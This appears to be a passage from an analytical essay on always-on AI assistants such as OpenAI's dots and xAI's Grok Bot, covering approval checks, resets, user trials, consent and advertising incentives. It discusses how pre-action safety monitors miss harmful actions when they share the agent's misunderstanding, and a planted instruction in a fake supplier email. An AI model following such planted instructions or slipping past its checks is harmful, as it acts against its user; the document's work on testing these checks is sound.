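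According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can set preferences through Custom Rules, which help define what a dot may do on its own, and a separate check takes place before a dot acts. Users also have permission settings for each connected app, which determine when ChatGPT can read an account or act on it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these settings don't change the access granted at the other service. Someone who wants to cut off a dot completely should disconnect the account and also revoke its access at that service.

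A second check on a dot's actions is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the dot. If a dot proposes 100 harmful actions and the check misses 10% of them, 10 get through. But if the check shares the dot's misunderstanding in half of the cases, it will miss all 50 of those and 5 of the rest, so 55 get through. A check that reads only the dot's account of what the user wants is especially likely to share its misunderstanding, so the check should also read what the user actually wrote.

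xAI's agent, Grok Bot, has rules and checks much like these, and xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* sets them out in detail. A feature called Auto Review examines each action before the Bot takes it. Most actions go ahead, and for the rest the Bot shows a card with the proposed action and its inputs. Auto Review considers what the user asked for in her own messages, but text in an email or on a web page doesn't count as her request. This is the right distinction for the fake supplier's message.

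The user can allow an action once, deny it, or choose "Always allow", which also saves a rule for similar actions. If the user denies it, the Bot won't try or ask again until they send another message. If an approval card from background work goes unanswered for 30 minutes, it expires and the Bot doesn't act.

| | OpenAI's dots | xAI's Grok Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Background work | Proactive research uses read-only tools | Email from background work waits as a draft until the user presses Send |
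| Rules | Custom Rules | Up to 20 "Allow automatically" and 20 "Ask first" rules; if both match, "Ask first" wins |
| Check before acting | A separate check | Auto Review, which the user can switch off unless an administrator requires it |
| Purchases | Plus users in the US can buy through Wallet with their approval, as Ortiz reports | A saved payment card fills in at checkout without a separate approval each time |

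Grok Bot users could give up more control than they expect in two ways. Switching off Auto Review also disables every custom rule, including the "Ask first" ones, so a user who switches it off because the automatic checks annoy her would also lose her own rule about external email. The other way is by saving a payment card, which xAI tells people not to do if they want to approve every payment.

OpenAI and xAI explain how their checks are supposed to work. xAI warns that Auto Review relies on a model and shouldn't replace limits on what the Bot can reach, but it gives no figure for how many harmful actions get through. OpenAI's internal testing has affected its releases. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that dots launched on the existing GPT-6 Astra model less than a day after OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. The delay is some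 evidence that OpenAI takes its own results seriously, but it doesn't show how well the check inside dots works.

An outside tester could measure that check by giving an agent several hundred tasks, some with planted instructions or wrong recipients. The tester would record the share of harmful actions the check stopped and the share of harmless ones it interrupted. Both matter because a check that stopped every action would catch all the harmful ones but be unusable.

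### A reset that removes everything

Deleting data from an assistant often leaves related data behind. OpenAI warns that turning off ChatGPT's saved memories deletes nothing, and that deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it. A user who wants to remove a fact completely has to delete both the chat and the memory. OpenAI's Atlas browser handled this better, because deleting browsing history also deleted the memories based on it. Users who delete a Grok Bot have to remove its files and sign out of any browser sessions themselves, because both remain on the cloud computer that all their Bots share.

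To test a reset, a tester should run the same recorded morning of user activity through the reset assistant and several new ones. Searching for leftover files isn't enough, because fine-tuned weights can preserve a habit without containing any readable text. New assistants will differ a little from each other by chance. If the reset one differs from them by more than that, for example by offering pie charts far more often, it has kept something from before the reset.

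### How people have reacted

The most informative reactions come from Gumbo's five participants, who let it monitor their screens for five days. They had to trust the researchers before they would install it. Some then forgot it was monitoring them. Some found true propositions judgemental, and Shaikh and colleagues list "overly candid propositions" among the system's limitations. Two participants found it so valuable that they asked to keep it after the study.

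Two out of five is encouraging for a research prototype, but it is very weak evidence about the public. Even if the five had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 85%. People who buy an assistant from a large company also won't usually have the participants' personal connection to its developers.

Participants who forgot about the recorder may have become comfortable with it, or they may have lost sight of what they had agreed to. A researcher could find out which by reminding them and showing them that day's record. Those who were comfortable would mostly carry on, while the others would start deleting things.

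The complaint about judgemental propositions matters because better accuracy won't fix it. "User avoids difficult sections of the report" may be correct, but the user would rather not read it. The assistant could instead store "User may want help with section 3", which is just as useful for offering help.

Other trials add little, apart from the drop in use that Kuo and colleagues saw among programmers. The early evidence on dots is mostly press reaction. Ortiz describes the launch as generally well received, and a TechRadar reviewer reports in *ChatGPT's new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* that a dot spotted something they had completely missed. A reviewer can notice a good surprise quickly, but a false belief or a leak could take months to show up.

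All of these people had agreed to try an assistant, so their reactions don't represent people who would have refused. If a company invites 100 people, 20 install its assistant and 8 still use it after three months, acceptance is 40% among those who installed it but 8% among those invited. A good survey would report both figures and ask people who refused or quit why they did. It should also describe a specific product, because "Would you like an assistant that anticipates your needs?" and "May this company keep a record of everything you do on your computer?" can both be asked about the same software.

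### Does consent settle the matter?

A simple argument for letting users consent to continuous monitoring is that nobody else has good grounds to object if an adult understands what the assistant records, finds the help worth it and can stop at any time. Taking that choice away would be disrespectful, and people already make a similar choice when they hire a human assistant who reads their mail.

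The argument is sound if its conditions hold, leaving aside her colleagues, who haven't agreed to have their messages read and for whom she can't consent. But continuous monitoring makes each condition harder to meet, and her attention is likely to fail first. If fifty approval cards in a row were fine, she will probably press "Allow" on the next one without reading the recipient's name. Psychologists call this habituation, a fading response to a repeated signal.

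People don't always ignore warnings. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings and found that Firefox users clicked through only about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, but Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate. Some of those clicks were reasonable, since certificate warnings are often false alarms, but people who see frequent false alarms also learn to stop reading the warnings.

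A user can catch more of an assistant's mistakes if it asks for approval less often. Suppose it would request approval 2,500 times a year, and 25 of the requests are wrong. If she skims them all and notices 20% of the errors, she stops 5. If an automatic check instead approves the routine requests and shows her only 250, including 20 of the wrong ones, she may have time to read them properly. If she then notices 90% of the errors, she stops 18. She would stop more errors than by skimming, on average, even if the check showed her only 6 of the 25. But the check approves the other errors without her seeing them, so anything irreversible should always require her approval. An "Always allow" option needs particular care, because one careless press saves a rule that stays in effect after she has forgotten it.

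Her original consent also covers less and less of the information the assistant has about her. She might start with the spreadsheet, add mail so that the assistant can find old reports, then add the calendar because it keeps missing deadlines. Each addition brings a visible improvement, and each request looks about as serious as the last, but the assistant can combine every new source with all the earlier ones. Seven sources make 21 pairs to compare, six of which come from adding the seventh. When an assistant asks for a new source, it should therefore show what it could infer by combining that source with the ones it already has. It should also regularly suggest dropping sources that no longer contribute to useful offers.

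Leaving an assistant also gets harder over time. After a year, a user who reset it would lose everything it has learned about how she works, so her decision to stay is weaker evidence that she is happy with the monitoring. Being able to take her user model to a competitor would make it easier to leave.

At work, the pressure can come from other people. OpenAI turns dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. This makes using a dot the norm, though it doesn't necessarily connect anyone's mail. OpenAI handles Computer History better, requiring an administrator to enable the feature and each member to opt in. Even so, an employee may not feel free to refuse if her manager can see her choice or sets targets that only people with an assistant can meet. A company could test this by comparing opt-in rates between teams where managers can see the choice and teams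 where they can't. On Grok Bot, a team can also share rules that apply instead of an employee's own, so she could lose an "Ask first" rule she relied on.

The provider has interests of its own. OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, and its help pages cover bidding strategies for advertisers and Sponsored Agents. In *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI promises that it doesn't share conversations with advertisers and never sells people's data. It could keep both promises and still steer its users, because it can decide which offer a person sees without giving advertisers any data.

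A small payment to the provider could lower its threshold for making offers. With the values from the earlier example (a benefit of 4, a false-alarm cost of 2 and a missed-opportunity cost of 1), the threshold for offering the chart was 2/7, or 0.29. If the provider earns the equivalent of 1 every time it displays a sponsored offer, its own best threshold drops to (2 − 1)/7, or 0.14. If it earns the same amount only when she wanted the offer, the threshold drops to 2/8, or 0.25. Payment per display distorts the decision much more, but she couldn't detect either change from a single offer.

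None of this shows that dots favour advertisers, but if they did, asking for the user's approval wouldn't protect her. She could approve a cheaper internet plan that a dot found without knowing that a better one was available. An auditor could check for this bias by running the same recorded activity with and without a sponsor and comparing which offers appear, how often, and in what order. A user who consents to monitoring hasn't consented to this kind of influence, and a provider could rule it out by keeping paid results out of proactive offers.

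Shao and colleagues make the best case for accepting some of these risks. They argue that assistants that wait for instructions mainly benefit people who already know when and how to ask. A newcomer who has never heard of a chart template won't request one, though she probably needs the help more than an expert does. Ruling out continuous observation would therefore hurt newcomers most.

This is a good reason to let people choose an observing assistant, but the "how" and the "when" require different amounts of monitoring. To help with the "how", the assistant only needs to see the screen on request. ChatGPT already has a feature like this, called an Appshot, which shares the current screen. The newcomer could send one and ask "What should I do here?" without knowing the word "template". To help with the "when", the assistant has to watch before she asks, but it may need only the current program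 and the last few minutes.

Keeping a longer record is justified only if it leads to better offers, and that takes time. Most people in Coco's trial got no helpful suggestion on the first day. A user deciding on day one therefore has little evidence of the benefit and hasn't yet seen what the assistant will infer about her. Recording could stop automatically after a week and resume only if she renews it. The renewal screen could show the offers she used next to the propositions about her.
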